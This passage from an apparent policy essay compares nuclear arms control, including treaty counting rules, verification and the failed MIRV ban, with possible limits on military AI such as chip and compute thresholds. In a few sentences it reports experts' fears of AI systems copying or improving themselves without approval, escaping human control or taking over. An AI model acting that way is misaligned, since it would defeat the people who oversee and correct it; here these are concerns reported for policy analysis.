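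Persuading Soviet leaders to limit missile defences took years. In July 1967, a month after the Glassboro summit, Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the party leadership in favour of a joint halt to missile defences. The leadership refused to let him publish his argument. According to von Hippel (2013), Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists, which former bomb scientists had founded in 1945, went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty.

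Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, the first book on how these networks affected the Soviet side, argues that their efforts mattered under Khrushchev, Brezhnev and Gorbachev. It traces how Khrushchev's approach to a test ban changed and how understanding grew that missile defences might feed the arms race. A review in *Physics Today* finds the argument powerful, particularly since officials in both countries tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs. Many other observers think the activists' influence was negligible.

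The roles reversed in 1983, when President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shield the United States from missiles, partly with weapons in space. A group of Soviet scientists led by Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist, wrote to ask whether American scientists had changed their minds about missile defence. Stone replied that his federation hadn't. Richard Garwin, an American physicist and longtime critic of missile defence, explained the weaknesses of the American designs to the Soviet group, which then advised its government to answer SDI with cheap countermeasures instead of building its own shield. Gorbachev took the advice, and most of the Soviet programmes he had inherited were gone within about two years. The Soviet scientists had also hoped to change American policy, but von Hippel judges that they had a negligible direct effect on the American debate.

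### The seismic stations at Semipalatinsk

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in the summer of 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly on the ground that nobody could verify a halt. That autumn, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that a private organisation might verify one if the American government wouldn't.

Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, was already pursuing a similar idea. He wrote to both leaders in early 1986 but was ready to give up after learning that the Soviet foreign ministry found his proposal unacceptable. Stone told him to try the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The Academy and the NRDC reached an agreement at a Moscow workshop in May, and less than two months later American seismologists were recording data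 in Kazakhstan, 100 kilometres from the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk.

Many members of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, disliked letting Americans in when the United States had offered nothing in return. Gorbachev asked Velikhov whether the project should continue. Velikhov later told von Hippel that he had answered, "Sorry boss, they are already here!"

Von Hippel thinks the stations probably had a bigger political effect than the Soviet test halt, because they showed that the Soviet government would accept monitoring on its soil. The House of Representatives passed a resolution calling for a mutual one-year halt if the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection. But the administration refused to stop testing, and American tests ended only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved and Congress had attached a moratorium to a spending bill.

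### Did scientists only tell governments what they wanted to hear?

Governments may have used these scientists when it already suited them. Haas accepts that leaders often consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, and to have someone to blame if it goes wrong. But he argues that experts brought in for this reason sometimes move the policy towards goals the leaders didn't have in mind.

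Missile defence is a fair test of scientists' influence because the Soviet government at first opposed limits. It changed its mind only after the United States had announced a missile defence of its own. A Soviet planner who had never heard the scientists' argument could still have preferred a treaty to an expensive race against American technology. On the American side, *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that Nixon's negotiators sought advantage over the Soviet Union as well as stability and disarmament. Velikhov (1989), in *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear‐Weapon‐Free World*, claims that scientists persuaded Soviet leaders to play down missile defences in the 1970s and 1980s, but he was one of those scientists. Most likely the scientists supplied the argument for limits, and the American programme gave Soviet leaders a reason to take it seriously.

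The seismologists' project at Semipalatinsk is harder for the sceptic to explain. The Soviet foreign ministry had refused one version of it, and Politburo members objected to the version that went ahead. It survived because one scientist had influence with Gorbachev and the Americans moved quickly. But Gorbachev wanted a test ban, and a leader who didn't could have sent the seismologists home. In Washington, where the president opposed a ban, the project helped change votes in Congress but did not change policy for six years.

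The sceptic is right that scientists did not overrule a determined leader in any of these cases. But the Soviet government did not have the single settled view that the sceptic attributes to governments. The foreign ministry, the Academy and the Politburo wanted different things, and the scientists gave one faction better arguments and sometimes a working demonstration. It probably also helped that Soviet power was so concentrated. Few scientists could reach Gorbachev, but one who did could change policy without winning over a legislature. The same might be true of China.

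Two criticisms of the literature should lower confidence in any general rule. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, says that most studies look at a single case and at natural scientists. Researchers who choose cases where experts were prominent will tend to miss cases where similar experts achieved nothing. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) argues that treating arms control as a technical way to stabilise deterrence neglects relations between the powers and the politics of ratifying a treaty.

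### How AI scientists compare

Maas argues from the nuclear precedent that organised expert communities can bring about arms control for military AI. The strength of this argument depends partly on how closely AI scientists resemble the expert communities Haas describes.

AI scientists come fairly close on values. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought Chinese and Western scientists together since 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. These red lines mostly leave open what armed forces may do with AI, so a scientist could accept all of them and still work on autonomous drones.

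The comparison is weakest on causal beliefs. The nuclear experts shared a short argument, that vulnerable forces create a temptation to strike first, while AI scientists have several competing ones. Some expect future systems to escape human control, while others worry about accidents, or about decision-support software that escalates a crisis. McNamara contrasts Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger of AI taking over, with experts who see little hard evidence of that danger and regard it as a distraction. AI scientists therefore disagree about what the problem is, whereas Wiesner and Wohlstetter agreed that protecting American missiles mattered and disagreed about whether a particular system would do it.

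Fujimoto and Benz complain that AI researchers concentrate on superintelligence and neglect nearer-term military risks. They want researchers to define what makes a military AI system destabilising, much as RAND did in its work on vulnerable bombers. Until then, a negotiator who asks which systems to limit first will get different answers from different experts.

Tests of validity are in some ways stronger than they were for nuclear weapons. Researchers in both countries publish in the same journals, use the same benchmarks and can rerun each other's experiments on models that anyone can download, whereas Velikhov's group had to analyse American space weapons from descriptions in aviation magazines. But the shared tests don't yet show how a model will behave in a real crisis, which is what matters most for arms control. Researchers can put a model through a simulated war, but they can't yet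 inspect its internal workings well enough to rule out dangerous behaviour, and Fujimoto and Benz think no such method would currently convince the whole field.

AI scientists also have no common policy aim that goes much beyond keeping humans in control. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by about 100 experts under Bengio, came out in February 2026. It covers general-purpose AI and deliberately makes no policy recommendations. Leaving them out probably makes the report easier for governments to accept, but it also means the report can't do what the Cambridge group did in 1960. AI scientists do ask for things in open letters, such as "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, but people can sign the same letter for different reasons. Even Fujimoto and Benz, who want AI researchers to lead on arms control, accept that it may be too early for arms control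 and suggest confidence-building measures as an alternative.

The most specific proposals come from people who are not AI scientists. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In September 2026, shortly before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi, two participants published recommendations in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed that AI should never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems.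 He also called for protecting energy, finance and healthcare systems, creating a military hotline for AI incidents, and agreeing on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries couldn't use the term for different degrees of autonomy.

This looks more like what the nuclear community's strategists did than what its physicists did. The proposals rest on a clear causal belief that a malfunctioning system could make an accident look like an attack and leave leaders only minutes to decide. But as reported, they include no way to check whether either side complies, and neither government has publicly endorsed them.

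### Employers, secrecy and borders

McNamara notes that AI's experts are closer to commercial interests than nuclear scientists on government programmes were. Nuclear scientists' employers also had a stake in policy. The American weapons laboratories, which would have lost much of their work under a test ban, argued that the Soviet Union could hide small underground tests. But critics such as Wiesner and von Hippel had university posts and could repeat the calculations without the laboratories' help. A few competing companies hold much of the knowledge about the most advanced AI systems, and some of them sell to the Pentagon. When a scientist at one of these companies calls for restraint, officials may wonder whether the company wants to slow its rivals. Professors and government institutes can give more independent advice if they can get access to the systems.

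AI scientists also know less about weapons than nuclear scientists did. Garwin had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, and Sakharov knew the Soviet programme from the inside. Most AI researchers have never seen a classified military system, and armed forces modify the commercial models that researchers do know. Including officers and diplomats in the expert community could make up for some of this missing knowledge. Cross has argued that expert communities should be defined to include more than scientists, and Fujimoto and Benz apply this argument to AI.

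Contact between American and Chinese scientists has become harder. The two governments renewed their general agreement on scientific cooperation in December 2024, but restricted it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, including AI. American export controls and visa rules, and Chinese worries about leaks, also discourage informal contact. The difference from the Cold War is smaller than it may appear, because contact was limited then too. In the early 1980s, the Federation of American Scientists had joined a partial boycott of Soviet science over the treatment of Sakharov, but it still accepted Velikhov's invitation. Millionshchikov and Velikhov could also reach their leaders, which may matter more than the number of scientists who meet. It is hard to judge from outside whether the Chinese participants in today's dialogues have that kind of access.

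### Agenda and verification

AI scientists can probably put an issue on the agenda, because they have already done it. McNamara gives experts some of the credit for the Biden administration's turn from voluntary guidelines to binding AI safety rules in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order behind those rules in January 2025, so the experts' influence was short-lived, much as Haas would expect when experts' ideas are not firmly established within the government. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had been running for five years and may have helped, although the principle committed both governments to so little that they could have accepted it without the dialogue.

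Ideas about military AI currently have an easier route into the Chinese government than into the American one. AI is a formal responsibility of the arms control department in China's foreign ministry, The Straits Times reports, while in Washington several agencies share responsibility for it. The US arms control agency, which Congress created in 1961, closed in 1999.

AI scientists can't yet supply a method for verifying how a military model behaves. The seismologists at Semipalatinsk could start within two months because explosions shake the ground and they already knew how to measure the shaking. Fujimoto and Benz hope that monitoring the use of computing power could serve a similar purpose. They suggest that the amount of computation may track danger more closely in military systems than in AI generally, a hypothesis they want others to test.

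Having a way to verify limits wouldn't guarantee a treaty either. In 1989, American officials said nobody could tell nuclear cruise missiles on ships from conventional ones. Velikhov and Cochran arranged a demonstration on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea, where an American team detected a warhead by its gamma rays and a Soviet helicopter detected neutrons from up to 70 metres away. START I still left the missiles out, and the two governments only made a political promise to deploy no more than 880 each.

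AI scientists could copy the Semipalatinsk project more easily than the treaties that followed it. American and Chinese researchers could test a method of monitoring chips in civilian data centres in both countries, without involving military systems. They would still need permission, and someone in each capital with the kind of access to leaders that Velikhov had to argue for it. A successful trial would at least give officials who favour limits some evidence that the method can work, rather than just a promise.

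## What did nuclear treaties count, and what could an AI treaty count?

For most of the history of nuclear arms control, the superpowers counted missile silos and other launchers rather than warheads. Silos are deep concrete shafts that take months to dig, and both sides' satellites could photograph every one, whereas a warhead fits in the back of a truck and can't be seen by satellite once it is inside a missile. Negotiators therefore limited launchers first. Over the next forty years, they worked out rules for estimating how many warheads each missile carried, and eventually let inspectors check.

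A treaty's unit of account is the object it counts, and its counting rule turns what the other side can observe into a number applied toward the limit. A numerical limit on military AI would need both. The nuclear rules are a useful guide partly because governments agreed to them even though the resulting counts were often inaccurate, sometimes by a factor of twenty.

### From launchers to warheads

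The 1972 Interim Agreement covered missile silos and submarine missile tubes, but not bombers or warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States could increase its submarine tubes from 656 to 710, and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950. Each side could add tubes only by dismantling the same number of older launchers.

This method didn't suit missiles on trucks. If a satellite photographs a truck on Monday and a truck fifty kilometres away on Tuesday, analysts can't tell whether it is the same one. The United States wanted to ban land-mobile ICBMs for this reason, but had to settle for a formal statement that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021).

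Launchers soon became a poor measure of what each side could destroy, because the negotiators had failed to ban MIRVs. The United States had the same 1,054 ICBM launchers in November 1978 as in 1972, according to SALT II data agreed by both governments and reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. By then, 550 of them held Minuteman III missiles, which had MIRVs and could carry three warheads each, so the 1,054 launchers could deliver about 2,150 warheads.

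SALT II dealt with this by adding sublimits. Each side could have up to 2,400 launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981. Within that total, at most 1,320 could be bombers with long-range cruise missiles or launchers for MIRVed missiles. At most 1,200 could be launchers for MIRVed missiles, and at most 820 of those launchers could be for ICBMs.

But the negotiators needed to know which missiles had MIRVs. The Soviet Union had tested three types of missile with both single and multiple warheads. The United States argued that nobody could tell how many warheads a missile carried once it was in its silo, so both sides should presume it carried the largest number seen in its tests. The Soviet Union eventually accepted this rule, which the Congressional Research Service (1982) sums up as "once MIRVed, all MIRVed". The treaty text, in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet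 Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, has a similar rule for launchers. If one launcher of a type had ever held or fired a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted against the MIRV sublimits. The Soviet Union also agreed to count every ICBM launcher around the towns of Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, although some held single-warhead missiles, because the launchers looked alike from above.

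START I limited warheads directly, to 6,000 a side, but the two countries calculated their totals instead of counting each warhead. They agreed on a number of warheads for each existing type of missile and multiplied it by the number of missiles deployed. For a new type, they would use the largest number of warheads it had carried in a flight test. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* includes a safeguard against cheating on this rule. If a missile went through the motions of releasing ten warheads in a test but released only one, it counted as ten.

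A state could also have built a large missile, tested it with few warheads and added more later. START I therefore counted most new types of missile as carrying at least as many of their lightest warheads as would fit within 40 per cent of the weight the missile could throw at a target. For example, if a missile could throw 4,100 kilograms and its lightest warhead weighed 200 kilograms, the 40 per cent share would be 1,640 kilograms, or 8.2 warheads. The missile would count as carrying at least eight, even if the state had tested it with only three.

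New START replaced these presumptions with a count of the warheads actually on each missile. The two sides exchanged lists and let inspectors check a sample. The treaty also counted a launcher as deployed only if it held a missile. The State Department's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* explains that START I had counted some empty launchers as deployed even if they could no longer fire.

The table shows how two weapons would have counted under each agreement. One is a missile that has flown with ten warheads but now carries six. The other is an American bomber that carries 20 long-range nuclear cruise missiles.

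| Agreement | The missile | The bomber |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I | 1 launcher | Nothing |
| SALT II | 1 launcher, also charged to the MIRV sublimits | 1 bomber, also charged to the 1,320 sublimit |
| START I | 1 delivery vehicle and 10 warheads | 1 delivery vehicle and 10 warheads |
| New START | 1 delivery vehicle and 6 warheads | 1 delivery vehicle and 1 warhead |

### The bomber that counted as one

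The missile count became more accurate with each treaty, but the bomber count became less accurate between START I and New START. START I allowed an American bomber to carry up to 20 long-range nuclear cruise missiles but counted each of the first 150 such bombers as ten warheads, so 150 bombers could carry 3,000 cruise missiles and count as 1,500 warheads. Soviet bombers could carry 16 and counted as eight, up to 180 bombers. Under New START, the same 150 American bombers would have counted as 150 warheads.

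The Federation of American Scientists (2010) applied the new rule to the forces of the time. The United States had about 2,100 deployed strategic warheads, of which 1,650 would have counted under the rule. Russia had about 2,600, of which 1,740 would have counted. The rule left out roughly 1,310 warheads, more than all the other nuclear powers had combined.

The United States had wanted to count real bomber weapons, but Russia refused to let inspectors into the storage bunkers at its bomber bases, according to the Federation. If inspectors had counted only the weapons on the aircraft, they would have counted zero, because neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* points out. So the two sides chose an arbitrary figure of one per bomber.

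American negotiators also had a strategic reason to treat bombers leniently. According to Steven Pifer, a former American diplomat quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, they believed bombers were the least destabilising nuclear forces. A bomber takes hours to reach its target and can turn back, so it is a poor weapon for a surprise attack. A rule that undercounts bombers' warheads encourages both sides to rely on bombers instead of missiles. The research project Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2010) acknowledged that the rule left out many warheads but didn't think it weakened the treaty.

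### Why a false number was still useful

The inaccurate counts were useful because both sides knew how inaccurate they could be. An American bomber counted as ten warheads could carry at most 20 cruise missiles, and START I banned ballistic missiles with more than ten warheads. American and Soviet planners could therefore work out the most warheads the other side could have deployed. For missiles, the count was usually already that maximum, since it assumed that every missile of a type carried its full load.

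An agreed rule also prevented disputes over warhead numbers. Without one, American intelligence might have estimated six warheads on a Soviet missile while Moscow claimed four, and neither could have proved its number without opening the missile. With a rule, they only had to agree on how many missiles there were and what type each was. A state sometimes used up part of its limit on warheads it didn't have, but both governments could accept that because the same rule applied to the other.

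Lamberth and Scharre find that simple rules generally work best in arms control. The nuclear treaties' counting rules were complicated, but two delegations with years to talk can define what counts as releasing a warhead. Armies in the middle of a war probably couldn't negotiate such detailed definitions.

A treaty that counts whatever is convenient can fail badly if states can easily switch to a substitute it doesn't cover. Before the First World War, European states banned poison gas, but only when it came from projectiles, the form negotiators expected the weapon to take. At Ypres in 1915, Germany released chlorine from canisters, which the wording technically allowed.

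### Five tests for a unit of account

The nuclear experience suggests five tests for anything that a treaty might count:

- **Discrete.** Both sides can say where one unit ends and the next begins.
- **Observable.** The other side can find and count the units at a price its rival will accept.
- **Slow to produce.** A state that breaks the limit can't build many more before the other side notices and responds.
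- **Tied to military power.** More units mean more ability to do the thing that the treaty is supposed to limit.
- **Stable in meaning.** One unit represents about the same military power at the end of the treaty as at the start.

No nuclear unit passed all five tests. A silo is discrete, visible and slow to build. START I counted a new silo 12 months after digging began, whether or not it was finished. But the number of silos became a weaker measure of military power once one missile could carry ten warheads. Warheads are more closely tied to military power, but they were almost impossible to observe until inspectors could visit. Negotiators dealt with each weakness by adding a rule, so a unit that fails one test may still be usable.

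Nuclear treaties also made some weapons easier to count. Mobile missiles are hard to count, but by 1991 the United States had stopped insisting on a ban. START I instead required each side to keep its truck-mounted missiles in restricted areas of no more than five square kilometres, with at most ten missiles in each and no more garage space than those missiles needed. The trucks could leave only for limited purposes.

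### What could an AI treaty count?

The table applies the tests to six candidates, and its ratings are rough judgments. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Candidate unit | Discrete | Observable | Slow to produce | Tied to military power | Stable in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | Yes | Large ones; small ones are easy to hide | No | Partly | No, because new software changes what they can do |
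| Autonomous functions | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Deployed models | Partly | No | Slow to train, instant to copy | Depends on the use | No |
| AI chips | Yes | With access to data centres | Yes | Indirectly | Partly, if weighted by speed |
| Training compute | Measurable, but not in natural units | Only with access to chips or records | For the largest models | Indirectly | No |
| Data-centre power | Measurable in megawatts | Yes, for large sites | Yes | Weakly | Partly |

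Drones look most like the weapons in nuclear treaties, but they can be built so quickly that limiting their number would be much harder. Russia and Ukraine have each reported building more than a million in a year. An extra thousand small drones might take a day to build and would matter little, whereas secretly building an extra thousand ICBMs would change the nuclear balance and give the other side years to notice. A numerical limit could work better for large uncrewed aircraft and ships, which are fewer, cost more and need bases.

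Many people worry about autonomy, but it can't be counted, because a drone that needs a person's approval before it fires may be physically identical to one that doesn't. Negotiators could borrow the MIRV rule, so that if any drone of a type had ever attacked without human approval, every drone of that type would count as autonomous. But a software update can give a whole fleet this ability overnight, without a new test that outsiders could see. To be safe, the rule would have to presume that almost any drone with a capable onboard computer is autonomous, and it would then count nearly all drones.

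START I also suggests why a promise to switch off a software function would not reassure a rival. The treaty let each side count fewer warheads on some existing types of missile. If the count fell by more than two, or if the missile was a Minuteman III, the owner had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and fit a new one. To reverse this, a state would have to build and install new parts, whereas it can reverse a software setting in seconds.

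Counting models does not work either, because anyone with a trained model's file can copy it at almost no cost and run as many copies as their chips allow. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal serves more than a million users with only a few models, so the number of models would be a very poor measure of how much the armed forces used them.

That leaves physical inputs. Chips are the closest equivalent to missile silos, because only a few factories make the most advanced ones and training the largest models takes many of them in one place. Baker limits his case for AI verification to this kind of training, and warns that the rules would work only if nobody could evade them by using ordinary commercial chips. Large data centres are also visible from outside because they need power lines and cooling equipment, but satellite images can't show whether they are training a military model or streaming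 films.

Newer chips calculate faster than older ones, so a treaty that counted only chips would become outdated as manufacturers improved them. A rule like START I's could fix this. The parties would agree on a speed for each type of chip, as the superpowers agreed on a number of warheads for each type of missile, and add up the speeds of each country's chips. Multiplying that total by the time the chips run would give an upper limit on how much training the country could do, though it would not show what the resulting models could do.

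### How quickly a compute limit loses its meaning

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less calculation. Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, the figure above which President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report their models. If the calculation needed for the same result falls by a factor *r* each year, then after *t* years it takes

10²⁶ ÷ *r*ᵗ FLOP.

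If training efficiency triples each year, a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP to train takes about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years, or 27 times less. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, it takes about 4.6 × 10²³, or 216 times less. A treaty that still banned only training above 10²⁶ FLOP would by then allow models far more capable than the ones it was meant to stop.

Threefold is close to the central estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). The paper found that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a 2.8-fold gain each year. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. Over three years, that range alone would put the compute needed between about 7 × 10²³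 and 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Sixfold is slightly faster than the top of the range.

These estimates may not apply well to a treaty negotiated now. They measure how well a model predicts text, not how well it plans an attack or finds software flaws. The data also end before developers began to get large gains from letting models compute for longer when they answer. A limit on training would not capture those gains.

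Efficiency gains also shrink the data centre that inspectors have to find. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, and uses 40 per cent of that speed in practice. It could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. It would draw about 150 megawatts, enough to power a small city, which would make it hard to hide. If efficiency tripled every year, then after three years about 3,700 of the same chips could produce the same capability in the same time. If efficiency rose sixfold every year, about 460 chips could, and they would fit in a large server room.

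MIRVs also changed what a launcher count meant, but SALT II limited the change by allowing at most ten warheads on an ICBM and fourteen on a submarine missile. If AI training becomes three times more efficient each year, it becomes ten times more efficient in just over two years and keeps improving. The SALT I negotiations took two and a half years. At that rate, a compute threshold proposed at the start of equally long talks would be nearly 16 times too lenient by the time a treaty was signed.

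One solution is to lower the threshold regularly. Baker suggests updating it so that it keeps covering high-risk training as algorithms improve. The parties could write a schedule into the treaty, such as dividing the threshold by three every year, but the real rate of improvement is uncertain. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years. If it improved only 1.8-fold, the threshold would be nearly five times too low and would catch models that nobody had meant to restrict. A joint commission could instead revise the threshold from new evidence, but each revision would be a negotiation, and the country ahead in algorithms would have a reason to hide the size of its lead.

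The erosion does less harm if the aim is to keep two rivals roughly level, as it was in SALT. If both have the same total compute and similar algorithms, new discoveries make both stronger and leave neither far ahead. This works while AI research is mostly public and people move between companies, but if the best methods become military secrets, two countries with equal numbers of chips could be very unequal without knowing it.

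### Is counting AI a category error?

Some critics object to the whole idea of counting. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that is generally sceptical of arms control, call it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. AI is a general-purpose capability, they argue, and countries compete in it through their industrial base, including chips, factories, talent and electricity. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with no change that an inspector could see. They conclude that none of the things that matter, from computing time to engineers, is suitable for inspections or ceilings. (A note at the end says that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the part containing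 this argument and that the authors edited it.)

Nobody can count AI capability, but the nuclear treaties did not count capability either. A bomber can carry conventional bombs one week and nuclear weapons the next, and New START counted it as one warhead whatever it was carrying. The superpowers counted objects that limited what each side could do, and an AI treaty could count chips for the same reason. Lamberth and Scharre list restrictions on computing hardware among the possible ways to verify an AI agreement.

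Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on tracking chips. They want strict export controls to deny China advanced hardware, including chips "already in the wild", and call hardware the most visible of the chokepoints. They admit that some chips get past the controls. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading Dell and Supermicro about where servers with restricted Nvidia chips would end up. If governments can't track chips well enough for a treaty, they will have trouble enforcing these controls too.

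An export control can do some good by making chips scarcer and more expensive, even if many get through, but a ceiling on chips requires a reasonable estimate of how many each country already has. The superpowers had the same difficulty with old stocks of bomb material in 1955. With chips, errors in the first count would matter less over time if the parties tracked new chips from the factory, because a chip is likely to be outdated in about five years, while plutonium lasts for thousands.

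Rented chips are a harder problem, because a company in one country can train a model on chips in another without moving any hardware. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents, which found at least eleven organisations seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. START I avoided the equivalent problem by forbidding both sides from basing strategic weapons outside their own territory. An AI treaty could hardly forbid foreign cloud computing, so it would have to count chips against whoever uses them, which requires customer records as well as a count of machines.

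Their argument is strongest on the economic cost. A ceiling on silos cost the civilian economy nothing, but most AI chips are used for civilian work, so a national ceiling would limit research, business and public services along with the armed forces. Baker's example rules avoid this. One would require developers to stop training a large model if its skill at cyberattacks reached a certain level on an agreed test. Countries could then own any number of chips, and inspectors would use the chips only to find and check the training that the rule covers. But the parties would again have to agree on what a model can do, which gives up the main attraction of the nuclear method.

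The effect of a ceiling would also depend on who is ahead. Dodge and Hochberg say that China is behind in AI hardware and wants a treaty to slow everyone else down. A freeze at current numbers would instead preserve the American lead, much as Johnson's 1964 proposal would have done with missiles. An equal ceiling would require the United States to stop or cut back while China caught up. Negotiators can sometimes soften such differences through the counting rules. In START I, the discounted bombers counted as up to 1,500 warheads for the United States and 1,440 for the Soviet Union, although the two countries had different types and numbers of aircraft. But by then their arsenals were roughly equal, and the rules only had to deal with differences in detail.

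## Could nuclear treaties limit what a weapon can do?

A ceiling on launchers doesn't stop a state from putting better missiles in them. Nuclear negotiators failed to ban MIRVs, the most important improvement of the period, but later had some success with rules that tied what a weapon could do to its size, shape or position. The problem is worse with military AI, because a software update can improve a weapon without changing anything a satellite could photograph.

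### The chance to ban MIRVs

President Johnson authorised the American MIRV programme in January 1965, partly as insurance against Soviet missile defences, and the first flight test followed in August 1968. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, uses American archives to trace the argument over a ban from that point.

The timing of a ban mattered because outsiders could see MIRVs only during tests. In a flight test, the missile releases its warheads one after another towards separate targets, and radars can track them. A State Department memo of March 1970, held by the National Security Archive, concluded that nobody could adequately verify a ban on deployment alone without very intrusive inspections. Verification would have to centre on flight tests, so a ban had to come before either country had tested enough to trust the weapon. By June 1969, the United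 States had flown seven tests of Minuteman missiles with MIRVs and planned 21 more over the next year.

Gerard Smith, who led the American arms control agency and would later lead the SALT delegation, proposed that spring that both countries "stop where we are" by freezing their launchers and banning both MIRVs and missile defences. His agency predicted that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of 400 heavy missiles, giving it 3,200 warheads to aim at about a thousand American silos. Nixon forbade Smith to present the plan. He and Kissinger saw MIRVs as a way to stay ahead in technology now that the Soviet Union was catching up in numbers.

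Each country did propose a ban in April 1970, but the two offers didn't fit together:

| Offer | Testing | Production | Deployment | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Required |
| Soviet | Allowed | Banned | Banned | None |

The American offer would have let the United States, which had already tested MIRVs, manufacture thousands and keep them in storage. The Soviet Union had not tested any and would never have been able to test them. The Soviet offer would have let Soviet engineers test until they caught up, while the Americans would have had to trust that no Soviet factory was making MIRVs.

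Kieninger argues that the White House designed its offer to satisfy Congress and to ensure that the Soviet government would refuse it. Nixon and Kissinger knew that the Soviets would not admit inspectors. John McCloy, who had been the negotiator in 1961 and now chaired a presidential advisory committee, complained to Nixon that critics could fairly call the proposal unreasonable. His committee and Kissinger's own science advisers thought American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors.

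Nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a fairer offer. In an interview archived by WGBH, a Boston public broadcaster, a member of the American delegation recalls asking the White House for permission to add a ban on production and being refused. Senior Soviet officials told him they believed their government would have agreed to stop testing, even though only the Americans had a tested MIRV. Their opinion is weak evidence of what the Politburo would have done, and the Soviet delegation had not raised MIRVs at the first round of talks in 1969. Kissinger thought the Soviet leaders weren't ready for a ban, but he could have tested that by making the offer.

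The chance shrank quickly after that. The United States finished its main tests in the summer of 1970, after which a ban on testing alone would have stopped only the Soviet Union.

### More warheads in the same silos

In June 1972, soon after the launcher freeze, Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, defended the agreement in a letter to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California. Haig wrote that the 1,710 American missiles it allowed added up to about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 for the Soviet Union. Reagan was a sceptic, so Haig had a reason to stress the American lead.

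The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973 and deploying them in 1974. According to Kieninger, it then added about 500 warheads a year to its ICBM force. At that pace, it would have added 4,000 by 1982, more than the Soviet total in Haig's letter, without any increase in ICBM launchers. Some American intelligence projections went as high as 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. SALT II would have ruled that out, since it allowed at most ten warheads on each of 820 launchers, or 8,200 in total, and only one on each remaining ICBM.

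By 1973, Kissinger was warning colleagues of "an unbelievable strategic problem" if Soviet MIRVs had no limit. He asked Brezhnev to stop testing them on land-based missiles while the United States kept the ones it had, a position he privately called so cynical that it embarrassed him. Brezhnev refused. In 1974, the two countries settled for a ceiling of 1,320 MIRVed missiles each, a number that later went into SALT II. Potter (1977) found that even people who disagreed about American policy in SALT I tended to agree that a future ban looked unpromising, because both sides had deployed MIRVs and neither was likely to let inspectors examine its warheads.

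For about two years, the two governments could have used a visible sign of MIRVs to verify a ban on them. The country that was ahead used most of that time to finish testing. A state with a lead in some military use of AI would be tempted to do the same, and its lead might also last only a few years.

### When is a missile a new missile?

SALT II allowed each side to test and deploy one new type of light ICBM, so the negotiators had to define "new". They chose features the other side could measure. Under the agreed statements in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1979), a missile was new if it had a different number of stages or a different type of fuel from existing missiles. It was also new if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (the weight it could send towards a target) differed by more than 5 per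 cent. An engineer could therefore change the length of an existing 20-metre, 35-tonne missile by up to a metre and its weight by up to 1.75 tonnes.

The one permitted new missile needed its own rule because designs change during development. A state could change the missile's size and weight until the 25th test launch, or until the last launch before deployment if that came sooner. But the measurements in the last 12 of those launches could not differ from one another by more than 10 per cent, and after that the design could vary by only 5 per cent. Without this rule, a state might have developed two or three different missiles and called them all the same type.

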